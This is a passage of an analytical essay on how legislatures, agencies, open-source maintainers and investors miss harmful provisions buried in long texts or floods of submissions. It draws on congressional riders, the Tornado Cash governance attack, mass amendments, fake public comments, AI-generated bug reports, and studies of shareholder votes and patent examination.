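If Young's account is right, 17 people read the clause and none of them stopped it. Exhaustion may partly explain this. Obey had heard that two aides fainted while reading another part of the package, after more than two days without sleep. Expertise probably mattered more. Conrad had told his staff to divide the bill by policy area, and according to the Congressional Record, Steve Bailey, a tax lawyer with more than 20 years' experience, spotted the clause and saw the problem immediately. The Senate Finance Committee said its own staff had also found the clause and had spent the day with its bipartisan tax staff trying and failing to remove it.

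Bill Frist, the Senate's Republican leader, presented the discovery as evidence that people had read the bill. "Democrats read it, Republicans read it," Frist said, according to The Washington Times (2004). His account was generous, because the House had already passed the bill and senators' offices had received it that morning.

After the clause was found, Conrad asked the Senate to delete it, but Stevens objected. In the Congressional Record, Stevens called the clause a bad mistake but said people would lose rights if other provisions did not take effect by Sunday. He promised that neither he nor Young would ever use the power. Conrad pointed out that both men were about to give up their chairmanships and that their successors had promised nothing. For a while, the clause was on its way into law even though nobody defended it, because the rest of the bill was urgent.

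The Senate dealt with this by passing a separate resolution that declared section 222 void. The House still had to agree, so Congress extended existing funding until December 8 to keep the government open in the meantime. The short extension gave Congress an acceptable fallback, and the clause never took effect.

### The appointment of prosecutors, 2006

In the next case, senators had nearly three months to read the text. US attorneys are the chief federal prosecutors in their districts, and the Senate must confirm them. When a post fell vacant, the attorney general could appoint an interim prosecutor for 120 days, after which the local federal court could choose a replacement. A bill to renew the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks in 2001, removed the time limit and the court's role. An interim prosecutor could then serve until the Senate confirmed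 a successor, or indefinitely if the president never nominated one.

Brett Tolman, an aide to Senator Arlen Specter, added the provision during the House–Senate negotiations at the request of the Justice Department. Specter, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said in February 2007 that he had learned of it only a few weeks earlier, from Senator Dianne Feinstein.

The negotiators filed their text in December 2005, with a note describing the provision as a fix for an inconsistency in the appointment process. A dispute over other parts of the bill then delayed the Senate's final vote until March 2006. Most senators were presumably reading the parts in dispute, and the note gave them little reason to look at the provision.

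The provision became a scandal only after the department used it. In December 2006 the department dismissed a group of US attorneys and installed Tim Griffin, a former aide to the president's adviser Karl Rove, as interim US attorney in Arkansas. Congress restored the old rule in June 2007, after a Senate vote of 94 to 2. The loss was harder to reverse than in the copyright case because the department had already used the power.

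### Two surprises in the 2025 budget bill

The One Big Beautiful Bill surprised Mike Flood, a Republican from Nebraska, as well as Greene. Flood told a public meeting in May 2025 that he had voted for the bill without knowing about a provision on contempt of court. The provision would have stopped federal courts from spending money to enforce contempt rulings against anyone who defied an injunction, unless the judge had required the plaintiff to post a bond. Judges often waive the bond when people sue the government, so the provision could have made many orders against the government unenforceable.

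The bill ran to more than 1,000 pages, and the House passed it by 215 votes to 214 early on May 22, only hours after its leaders released their last changes. That fits Greene's complaint that members get the full text too late. But House committees had published both of these provisions more than a week earlier, and 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress on May 16 to oppose the moratorium on state AI laws. Greene and Flood could have known about the provisions if they or their staff had followed the committees' work.

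The bill passed by one vote, so it would have failed if either of them had voted no, although the leaders might then have won over somebody else.

Neither provision became law. The Senate removed the moratorium, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, ruled against a revised version of the contempt provision. That ruling relied on a technical rule about budget bills, which would not have kept the provision out of an ordinary spending package.

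### A $500,000 claim for senators

In the clearest recent case of leverage, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, added a provision to the package that was to end a 43-day government shutdown. He was responding to the disclosure in 2025 that the FBI had analysed the phone records of several Republican senators while investigating attempts to overturn the 2020 election. The provision let senators sue the federal government for at least $500,000 each if investigators searched their phone records without telling them, and Roll Call (2025) reported that it also applied to past searches. Fox News' *House jams Senate by attaching repeal of Jack Smith provision* reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had agreed to it.

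Few people outside the leadership seem to have known about the provision. Senator Martin Heinrich, the top Democrat on the subcommittee responsible for that part of the package, complained to Fox News that the leaders had added it at the last moment without consulting the subcommittee. House Appropriations Committee chairman Tom Cole and other House Republicans told Deseret News (2025) that they had not known about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson learned of it only after the Senate had passed the bill, according to NOTUS's *House Jams Senate With Measure Stripping Senators’ Abilities to Sue*.

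By the time the House voted on November 12, Democrats were using the provision to attack the package, and many Republicans were angry about it. House Republicans passed the package anyway, since any change would have sent it back to the Senate and prolonged the shutdown. NOTUS reported that Greg Steube of Florida was the only House Republican to vote no because of the provision.

For the others, accepting the rider was far cheaper than keeping the government closed. If ten senators had collected $500,000 per search, with ten searches per senator, the total would have been $50 million. Thune could have asked for far more and still got the package through.

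A week later the House voted on the provision alone and rejected it 426 to 0, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Clash Over Law That Could Net Senators Millions* (2025). As with the Senate's vote on the AI moratorium, the margin may exaggerate the opposition, but it is hard to believe that a majority of the House ever wanted the provision.

The unanimous vote had no effect because the Senate did not take up the repeal. Lindsey Graham, one of the senators who stood to benefit, blocked several attempts to bring it to a vote. The House then used Thune's method. On January 22, 2026, it voted 427 to 0 to attach the repeal to spending bills that had to pass by January 30, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026). The Senate had to accept the repeal or change the package and risk another shutdown. Ralph Norman, a House Republican,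 said, "Let them own it if they want to object to it."

Graham held up the package for about a day, then gave way in return for promises of votes on two other bills, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes spending package with Homeland Security punt* (2026). Because of a separate dispute over immigration enforcement, the Senate replaced the package's full-year funding for the Department of Homeland Security with a two-week extension. It then passed the package 71 to 29 on January 30. The House had to vote again because of the change, and part of the government shut down for four days.

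Roll Call's *Trump signs major spending package while immigration talks continue* (2026) reports that the House cleared the package 217 to 214 on February 3 and President Trump signed it the same day. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich confirmed that the package still included the repeal. This ended senators' right to sue after just under twelve weeks.

The repeal was itself a rider on a must-pass package, but the House was probably not exploiting the Senate in turn. Many Republican senators had been as surprised by the original provision as the House was, and Heinrich had tried to repeal it from within the Senate. Graham's objections and the leadership's control of the schedule seem to have been the main obstacles to repeal there, rather than a majority in favour of the payments. But nobody can be sure without a separate Senate vote.

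### A proposal that changed after the vote

Unlike legislators, the people who governed Tornado Cash in May 2023 could not count on a proposal staying the same once they had approved it. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Holders of a token called TORN govern it by voting on proposals, each of which is a computer program. If a proposal passes, the program runs with full authority over the governance system, and no official has to carry it out.

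An attacker submitted a proposal whose description said it used the same logic as one the voters had already approved, but the attacker had added a function that could delete the proposal's program. After the voters passed it, the attacker deleted the program and put a different one at the same address, which Ethereum's rules at the time allowed if the author had prepared for it. The governance system had recorded the address and not the code, so it ran the substitute. This gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 legitimate ones.

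The program was tiny compared with a spending bill, and voters had days to examine it. A line-by-line comparison with the earlier proposal would have exposed the extra function, but not the substitute, which the attacker could supply after the vote. A careful reader therefore also had to work out why anyone would want a proposal that could delete itself. The description discouraged people from looking, because few reviewers recheck code they believe they have already reviewed.

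Security researchers explained the trick publicly after the attacker had taken control. The attacker could now withdraw TORN that other holders had locked up to vote, and took several hundred thousand tokens. Users' deposits in the main mixing pools were safe because the governance system could not change the code that held them. Within a week the attacker proposed giving control back, and the proposal passed. The other holders could not have forced this, because the attacker could outvote them.

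### Who found the provisions

| Provision | Who raised the alarm | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recordings, 1999 | A law firm and a union official | Just before the House vote | Congress repealed it after 11 months |
| Tax returns, 2004 | Tax specialists on Senate staffs | After the House vote, before the Senate's | It never took effect |
| Interim prosecutors, 2006 | Senator Feinstein and others | After the Justice Department used it | Congress repealed it after 15 months |
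| AI moratorium, 2025 | State attorneys general and other opponents | Before the House vote | The Senate struck it out |
| Senators' lawsuits, 2025 | Members whom the leaders had not consulted | After the Senate vote, before the House's | Congress repealed it after 12 weeks |
| Tornado Cash, 2023 | Security researchers | After the program ran | The attacker gave control back within a week |

The people who caught these provisions mostly had special knowledge of the subject or something to lose. The chairmen responsible for the packages did not catch them, and some did not know what their own bills contained. Stevens and Specter both discovered that aides had settled a provision without them. A chairman has to keep a whole package moving and cannot study every section as closely as a tax lawyer who receives only the tax sections. Artists' lawyers had a strong reason to read a few words of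 copyright law that most members would have skipped.

This suggests sending each provision to the people it affects, as well as giving every member more time to read the whole text. In 1999 a few days might have been enough if the negotiators had shown the clause to a lawyer for the musicians. In 2006 nearly three months were not enough, even though the text was public. Consultation would not have helped the House in November 2025, because its problem was a lack of leverage.

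Warnings from opponents are less useful than they look in hindsight. On the day of the 2004 vote, before anybody had exposed section 222 on the Senate floor, Hoyer told the House that such bills often contained things neither chamber knew about. He was right, but he didn't say which part of the bill to check. Even specific warnings are easy to discount when they come from the other party, which can be expected to attack any major bill. House Democrats criticised the AI moratorium in committee, and Greene still missed it. Members would probably take a warning more seriously from somebody who otherwise supports the package.

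### The riders nobody found

These cases cannot show how often riders slip through, because a rider enters the record only if somebody notices it. Suppose that 20 outrageous riders and 200 dull ones become law, and that people notice 80% of the outrageous ones but only 5% of the dull ones. The record would then contain 16 outrageous riders and 10 dull ones, which would suggest that most riders are outrageous when only one in eleven is.

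The record also makes riders look easier to undo than they are. Journalists and historians retell the cases in which Congress reversed itself, partly because reversals produce hearings, votes and confessions. Even in a famous case like the 2004 package, much can escape attention. The Senate's resolution dealt only with section 222, but Obey listed other provisions that neither chamber had voted on, including limits on court review of timber sales in Alaska and the removal of wilderness protection from areas of Georgia. He thought some of the unvoted provisions reasonable and others not.

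Drafters can also remove provisions. According to Obey, the leadership had removed several provisions from the same package that majorities in both chambers had supported, including one that would have eased the embargo on Cuba. Someone reading the final text would notice the removals only if they remembered the earlier version. Most of the well-known cases involve additions, perhaps because a provision is more likely to cause a scandal when people can quote it.

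Claims of ignorance are also hard to trust, because a member who has voted for something unpopular has every reason to say she did not know about it. A New York Times editorial that Conrad had reprinted in the Congressional Record mocked legislators for always being shocked when such a clause comes to light. Coble and Young, who helped run the process, instead had reason to stress how many aides had seen the text, since a provision that everybody could read does not look like a trick.

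Some of these accounts deserve more trust than others. Berman admitted that he knew about the copyright clause and misjudged it, which was more embarrassing than claiming ignorance. Golodner's phone call came before the vote, so it cannot have been an excuse invented afterwards. Johnson's claim that he didn't know about the senators' provision is harder to check, though Cole and several senators also said that the leaders had kept them out of it. Greene's and Flood's accounts rest on little except their own word, and the public record shows only that they had the opportunity to know.

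Even reliable testimony about well-known cases would not show how often provisions pass without members knowing about them. To measure that, a researcher would have to take a random sample of provisions from packages that had passed, including the many provisions that never caused trouble, and find out who knew about each one before the vote. Members would have to recall what they knew about provisions nobody had asked them about, and for most of these the researcher would have no hearing transcript to check their memories against.

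## Flooding reviewers with amendments, comments and submissions

The effect of flooding depends mainly on how the reviewer treats the items she has no time to check. Suppose she receives 400 proposals, one harmful and the rest good. She has time to check 40 properly and picks them at random.

| What she does | Chance that the harmful proposal passes | Good proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 40 and leaves the rest waiting | 0% | About 40 |
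| Checks 40 and refuses the rest | 0% | About 40 |
| Checks 40 and approves the rest unread | 90% | 399 |
| Skims all 400 and spots harm 20% of the time | 80% | 399 |

The first two responses help a drafter who wants to stop an institution from getting anything done. A drafter who wants the harmful proposal approved needs one of the last two, which turn the queue into a package that nobody has really read. A single vote to approve all 400 would do the same. Reviewers may also become more inclined to approve or reject as they tire, but in most of the following cases the institution chose its response openly.

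### Amendments written to block a bill

In September 2015 the Italian Senate was considering a constitutional reform that would have replaced it with a much weaker chamber of regional representatives. Roberto Calderoli, an opposition senator from the Northern League, filed 82,730,460 amendments, according to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015). Software wrote nearly all of them by making tiny changes to the same sentences. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano described three algorithms that moved commas and swapped words. Calderoli gave the example of an amendment containing the word "pear", which the program would rewrite with "fruit" and then with "vegetable".

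Each extra amendment took Calderoli almost no effort, but the Senate's rules required staff to print every one on a separate sheet. The news agency AGI expected the printing to use 412 tonnes of paper. Spending one second on each amendment, day and night, would have taken senators more than two and a half years.

Calderoli can hardly have expected the Senate to adopt many of his amendments. According to FIRSTonline, he told reporters that he had waited until 8:30 for the majority to contact him and filed them when it didn't. That sounds like a bargaining threat. Flooding is usually a way to hide something, but someone who floods to block a bill wants everybody to notice because the volume gives them leverage.

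The threat failed. Calderoli withdrew about 10 million amendments, and the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled most of the others inadmissible. Grasso argued that examining them would set a precedent for blocking parliament indefinitely, Adnkronos reported. He could not have checked that each one was frivolous, so any serious proposal among them was rejected too.

Even then, 383,500 amendments remained, by Blitz Quotidiano's count. Voting on them at a minute each would have taken almost nine months without a break. Italian senators can use a shortcut called the "kangaroo", in which a vote against one amendment also removes similar ones. The Senate passed the reform in October, but voters rejected it in a referendum the following year.

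In 2023, Canada's Conservatives tried something similar on a smaller scale, proposing nearly 20,000 committee amendments to Bill C-50, which dealt with jobs in the shift to clean energy. Debate records on openparliament.ca (2023) show one member of parliament asking how humans could produce so many so quickly, and whether the Conservatives had used AI. The governing Liberals later accused the Conservatives of using AI, which the Conservatives denied, according to CTV News' *Liberals accuse Conservatives of using AI for amendments to jobs bill*.

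The number of amendments does little to settle the dispute. Years before chatbots could draft well, Calderoli filed about 4,000 times as many. Jonathan Wilkinson, the minister responsible, called the amendments "robo-amendments" and complained that they made the same change repeatedly in different sections, according to openparliament.ca. If so, party staff could have produced them with a simple script or by copying and pasting.

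Just over 200 amendments were left when the bill returned to the full House in 2024. Some deleted whole clauses and others changed a few words. CTV News reported that members expected to vote for up to 15 hours in a row, which works out at about four and a half minutes per amendment. At that rate, voting on all 20,000 amendments would have taken about 1,500 hours. According to the House of Commons journals, the Speaker chose which amendments to consider and grouped them for debate. The bill became law that June.

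In both countries the flood took up the majority's time but did not stop the bill. Shortcuts like these do not help the flooder's amendments, because a majority that votes on them in blocks will vote no. They may help whoever drafted the bill, because a legislature that cuts debate to get past 20,000 frivolous amendments also spends less time on the serious ones and on the bill's own clauses. A government with a weak clause to protect might therefore welcome an opponent who floods the committee.

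### Millions of invented citizens

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they change a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that New York's attorney general later found nearly 18 million of them were fake. At one minute per comment, one person working full time would have needed about 180 years to read them all.

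The broadband industry funded a $4.2 million campaign to repeal net neutrality. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of them made up the responses instead, according to the attorney general's report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021). This produced 8.5 million fake comments, at roughly 50 cents each. A college student in California submitted about 7.7 million against repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

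Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication. The companies had paid for volume, and their contractors found it easier to invent people than to recruit them. So the industry's flood of comments was deliberate, though the companies may not have intended the fraud.

The FCC repealed the rules that December. The attorney general's report says that many of the fake comments gave the agency "cover" for the repeal. They probably did not change the result, because the FCC's chairman already favoured repeal and agencies must answer the significant arguments in the comments, whether one person makes them or a million. But the fakes made the total almost worthless as a measure of public opinion, and they made it harder to find the roughly four million comments that may have been genuine.

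### The document at number 137

Patent applicants can flood an examiner with documents to get a patent approved. A US patent examiner has to grant a patent unless there is a legal ground for refusal, often an earlier document that describes the invention or makes it obvious. Applicants must disclose any such documents they know about. An applicant with a damaging document can comply by putting it at number 137 in a list of 300. The examiner would need 25 hours to give each document five minutes. If she misses the damaging one, the applicant gets the patent and can truthfully say that the Patent Office had the document.

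Many long lists have an innocent explanation. A court may refuse to enforce a patent if the owner deliberately withheld an important document, and until recently it cost nothing to add an irrelevant one, so cautious lawyers cite everything. The law firm Sterne Kessler quotes figures from the office showing that about 13% of lists contain more than 50 items and about 4% contain more than 200. The office puts the cost of handling large lists at $10 million a year and says much of their content is clearly irrelevant. This is good evidence of a burden on examiners, but it cannot show how many applicants were hiding something.

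### Volume that nobody coordinated

In 2026 several reviewers, including Daniel Stenberg, faced floods of submissions that nobody had organised. Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project had run a "bug bounty" since 2019, paying people to report security flaws, and Stenberg credits it with finding 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. By 2025, however, people hoping for a reward were sending AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

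Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, that worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

The junk soon disappeared, but Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before AI. Ending the rewards may have put off people who were only guessing. Better AI models probably explain more of the change, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

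Accurate reports turned out to be harder to cope with than false ones. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer, according to Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). About ten new reports a day were coming in that month. At four hours each, they would have kept five people busy full time. The curl project couldn't discard them either, because if it declined to register a real vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and somebody else would register it.

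In June the curl project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports during July so that its maintainers could rest (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). This fits the second row of the table, or perhaps the first, since people could send the same reports in August. Attackers with the same AI tools could keep working during the pause.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below the threshold for private handling. Stenberg doesn't expect the change to reduce the work per report, but more people can share it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that attackers may learn about a flaw before there is a fix.

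One large batch of reports came from a scan that a curl maintainer had signed up for, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. On November 5, an Anthropic service that scans free software sent the project a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which the service rated low in severity.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026), he announced that he would not look at any sent after November 25 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. Readers with AI tools were finding errors faster than he could verify them. When he sampled the recent reports at random, the vast majority repeated something that another reader had already sent. Duplicates are to be expected when many people run similar tools on the same text without knowing about one another.

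A public list of known errors should prevent many of these duplicates, because the uncoordinated senders want to be useful and most will follow a rule once they know about it. It would not have stopped Calderoli, who made duplicates on purpose, because deliberate flooders look for ways around a rule.

Even an uncoordinated flood of submissions can help an attacker. Someone who wants to slip a malicious change into a program no longer has to send hundreds of decoys if other people's AI tools are already flooding its reviewers.

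### Caps and fees

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 papers in each of the last two years. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions with the new rules and many more without them. The public list on the STOC website reached 1,665. With 99 committee members, that is about 17 papers each, compared with about 8 at the old volume.

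Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. It may have held some people back, since numbers 36 to 40 on the list all share one author. But a limit per author cannot do much when the number of authors grows. Even if everybody submits only one paper, a conference will receive twice as many papers when twice as many people submit.

The machine learning conference ICLR tried to limit submissions by allowing only one paper from anyone who had never published at a major conference in the field, and up to 20 from everyone else. Submissions still rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, according to STOC. A tighter limit on newcomers might have slowed the growth more, but newcomers include students with good work and no publication record.

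Caps also depend on being able to identify submitters. Curl's banned reporters came back the next day under other names, which STOC's authors would find hard to do because STOC requires named human authors. A limit of one comment per person at the FCC would not have stopped the California student's 7.7 million comments if each had carried a different name.

STOC also requires authors to record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining their paper. This takes up the authors' time but not necessarily the reviewers', who may skip it. People who want to submit a paper they don't understand have to do some work first, at least until AI can make a convincing video for them.

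A fee raises the cost of volume more directly. Since January 2025, the US Patent Office has charged applicants by the total number of items they list, with thresholds at 50, 100 and 200, according to the USPTO's *Quick Reference Guide to the Information Disclosure Statement (IDS) Size Fee*. Sterne Kessler gives the amounts as $200 for more than 50 items, $500 for more than 100 and $800 for more than 200, with earlier payments counting towards the higher fees.

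This charge gives a cautious lawyer a reason to ask whether the 51st document matters, but it will do little to deter somebody who is hiding a document that could sink a valuable patent. An applicant who has listed 201 items can add another thousand at no extra charge, making the damaging one even harder to find. A charge that kept rising with each item would close this gap, but it would also penalize applicants who have hundreds of relevant documents to disclose.

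Fees are also hard to justify outside commercial settings. A fee of one euro per amendment would have cost Calderoli more than €82 million, but charging for amendments would give rich parties more say than poor ones. Citizens should not have to pay to comment on a rule either.

The curl project instead lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg's weekly notes of October 24, 2026. He suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their AI agents have written for them. Under STOC's rule, an author can send all five papers on the last day, whereas a curl contributor with two open changes has to wait until the maintainers have dealt with one before sending another. This keeps any one contributor from getting far ahead of the reviewers, but a hundred contributors could still have 200 changes waiting.

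## What voting, filing and examination records show

Large sets of routine records are less selective than the famous cases because they also include proposals nobody noticed. Text-matching, for instance, can trace bills that were absorbed into larger ones, whether or not they caused a scandal. These records rarely reveal a drafter's intent, but they show how thousands of reviewers responded to bundled votes, long texts and heavy workloads.

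### Shareholder votes on bundled proposals

Cox and colleagues examined 1,349 proposals that managers of US companies put to their shareholders between 2003 and 2012, most of them changes to company charters and bylaws. They counted bundles in four ways.

| What counts as a bundle | Number | Share of the 1,349 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more distinct items | 388 | 28.8% |
| The same, with at least one important item | 317 | 23.5% |
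| The same, with at least two important items | 252 | 18.7% |
| Two or more items, with an important one that weakens shareholders' rights | 84 | 6.2% |

The sample exaggerates how common bundling is, because most of its proposals came from categories for proposals that did not fit a single topic, where bundling is easy. Companies made 3,143 governance proposals of all kinds in those years. Even if every proposal outside the sample contained only one item, 12% of the total would still have been bundles.

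Most of the bundles look harmless. More than half included a change that made all directors stand for election every year, which shareholders generally want. But 84 bundles are worrying because they weakened shareholders' rights. On average, shareholders cast 13.6% of votes against these, compared with 4.2% against bundles overall.

Many large investors pay a firm to advise them how to vote. The biggest of these firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), recommended rejecting 31 of the 84. About a quarter of the votes went against those 31, but 24 of the 31 still passed. ISS supported the other 53, often because it thought the good items outweighed the bad.

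In 2011, for example, the biotechnology company Life Technologies asked shareholders for a single vote on three changes. ISS liked the first, which introduced annual elections for all directors. It objected to the second, which restricted where shareholders could sue, and to the third, which it thought could help managers resist a takeover. ISS still recommended voting for the package, and only 0.7% of votes went against it. The company did not need to hide the two unwelcome changes, which ISS had described in its report to clients, because the annual elections gave managers enough leverage to get them approved.

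Shareholders seem to rely heavily on this advice. Cox and colleagues also had recommendations from Glass Lewis, the second-largest adviser, for 329 of the bundles. The share of votes against a proposal was 2.0% when neither firm objected, 9.4% when only Glass Lewis objected, and 26.1% when only ISS objected, about the same as when both did. ISS clients typically hold 20% to 30% of the shares in a medium or large company, and Glass Lewis clients hold 5% to 10%, so this is roughly what would happen if clients simply followed their adviser. However, each group that drew an objection had only 12 to 17 proposals.

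The advisers often disagreed. At least one objected to 46 of the bundles, but both objected to only 17. If specialists cannot agree whether a package is good for shareholders, an investor with hundreds of votes to cast has little chance of working it out alone. ISS didn't make this easier, since it mentioned in its reports that a proposal was a bundle in only 13% of cases.

These records cannot show how many unwelcome items passed because of bundling. Some might have passed on their own, and Cox and colleagues did not compare the bundled votes with separate votes on the same items. The votes also don't prove that advisers change shareholders' minds, since ISS may object to proposals that shareholders would have disliked without its advice.

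### Changed wording in company reports

US public companies file one annual and three quarterly reports a year. They reuse most of the previous year's text, so a new sentence may mean something has happened. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) compared each of about 345,000 reports from 1995 to 2014 with the company's report for the same period a year earlier.

They measured similarity in four ways. One, the Jaccard measure, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words out of six, a similarity of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only two words out of eight with the first sentence, a similarity of 0.25. A second measure also counts how often each word appears, and the other two count the edits needed to turn one text into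 the other.

All four measure how much a text has changed, not how much the change matters. "We do not expect demand to increase" shares five words out of seven with the first sentence, a similarity of 0.71, although it means the opposite. One might expect such crude measures to predict very little.

Changes in companies' reports predicted share prices. Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most. With every company weighted equally, the strategy earned between 18 and 45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month, depending on the measure of similarity. With companies weighted by market value, it earned 34 to 58 basis points a month, or up to about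 7% a year. Returns that depend on tiny, rarely traded companies usually shrink when large companies get more weight, but these grew.

The paper's better-known figure of 188 basis points a month, over 22% a year, comes only from changes to the risk factors section, with equal weights and on one of the four measures. Cohen and colleagues describe their results for individual sections as suggestive, so the figures for whole reports are safer to use.

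Share prices did not react when the reports came out. In February 2010 the medical company Baxter filed a report that mentioned its Colleague infusion pump 79 times, compared with 28 the year before. Baxter had previously warned of possible "additional charges" related to the pump, and now warned of "substantial additional charges". Its share price barely moved for two months, then fell by more than 20% in about two weeks as the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening oversight of such pumps and that Baxter was recalling its own.

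Cohen and colleagues found other signs that investors were missing the changes. They used download logs to see which reports people had fetched together with the previous year's version, presumably to compare them. Where more readers did this, changes in wording predicted later returns less well, and the price moved more at publication. Among companies whose reports explicitly compared results with the previous year's, the value-weighted strategy earned only 9 basis points a month, too few to distinguish from zero, while it earned 53 among the rest.

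A member of Congress who skips a bill may be acting rationally, whereas an investor who had compared Baxter's two reports could have made money from it. Investors are not ratifiers, but if they missed changes in a public document despite that incentive, reviewers with no personal stake will probably miss more.

The study does not show that companies were trying to hide anything. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and companies have good reason to disclose bad news, because shareholders often sue when they omit it. A lawyer who adds a warning to a 44,000-word report may only want to be able to say later that the company gave one. The warning protects the company whether or not anyone reads it, just as listing a damaging document at number 137 protects a patent applicant. The data also end in 2014. Investors can now have a language model compare two reports in seconds, so such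 changes may no longer go unnoticed for so long.

For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those looked at only a small part of it.

This is a problem for the argument that a few careful readers protect everybody else, which assumes that enough buyers will refuse bad terms to make a seller offer good ones to all. If two shoppers in a thousand read the licence and both walk away, the seller loses 0.2% of its sales, so a clause that raises profits by more than that is worth including. Shoppers who skip the licence may still be behaving sensibly, since they cannot negotiate the terms and might learn about the worst ones from reviews or the news.

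### Announcements on busy days

Presidents seem to time some of their more controversial orders so that the orders get less news coverage. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (2022), Milena Djourelova and Ruben Durante compared the dates of US executive orders over about four decades with what was in the news. Presidents were more likely to sign an order on the eve of a day when other important stories dominated coverage.

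The pattern appeared only when the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress and were more likely to criticise the order. It was linked to news the White House could have predicted, such as a scheduled event, but not to surprises. Both facts suggest that presidents chose the timing deliberately. If the timing were coincidental, the party in control of Congress should matter less. However, an executive order does not need Congress's approval, and the study does not establish that good timing spared presidents any opposition.

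Companies have a similar reputation for releasing bad results on Fridays, when investors are supposedly distracted by the weekend. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2009), Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet found evidence of this distraction. The immediate market response to Friday announcements was 15% weaker than the response to announcements on other weekdays, and the delayed response was 70% stronger.

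Later work cast doubt on the explanation. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (2016), Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko found that companies that announce on Fridays get a weaker response on other days too, so the difference seems to come from the companies rather than the day. In 2015, Ed deHaan, Terry Shevlin and Jacob Thornock found that managers tended to report bad news on Fridays, but that investors were no less attentive then. Attention did fall after the market had closed and on days when many companies reported at once, and managers used those times for bad news as well.

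Managers probably try to time bad news, but Friday may be a poor day to release it. The timing of an announcement is therefore better evidence of what the drafter hoped for than of what reviewers missed.

Cohen and colleagues ran a related test on the changes in company reports. Their strategy earned 47 basis points a month for reports filed on days with more than 100 earnings announcements, compared with 30 for reports filed on other days. Distraction would produce a gap in this direction, but both estimates are so imprecise that the gap could easily be chance.

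### Patent examiners with less time

Few records isolate the effect of time on a reviewer, because hard cases tend to get more time. Patent records come close, because the US Patent Office gives its examiners fewer hours per application as they rise through the pay grades, cutting the time by 10% to 15% at each step. An examiner who climbs from grade 7 to grade 14 has about half as much time for the same kind of work.

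In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so examiners do not receive better inventions once promoted. Some promotions raise pay without cutting review time, which helps separate the effect of time from that of seniority.

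As patent examiners' time fell by half, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. They also searched less for earlier documents and rejected fewer inventions as obvious. An obviousness rejection takes especially long because the examiner may have to piece together several documents and explain why a specialist would have thought to combine them.

Examiners granted more patents after promotions that cut their review time. Frakes and Wasserman found that inventors who received US patents after these promotions were less likely to also obtain them in Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar but the offices spend more on each application. This suggests that many of the extra patents were weak, rather than that experienced examiners had stopped making unreasonable objections. It does not show that any particular patent was invalid.

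An examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, including the search, the written decisions and any discussion with the applicant's lawyer. The list of 300 documents alone would take longer. Frakes and Wasserman did not study long lists, but their results suggest that an applicant who uses up an examiner's time is more likely to get a grant, even if no single document is damaging.

In a later briefing for congressional staff, they estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). This estimate is less certain than the comparison between grades, because the records don't include examiners with twice the hours of a junior examiner. Doubling a senior examiner's hours would only give her as much time as junior examiners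 already have.

### Voters near the end of the ballot

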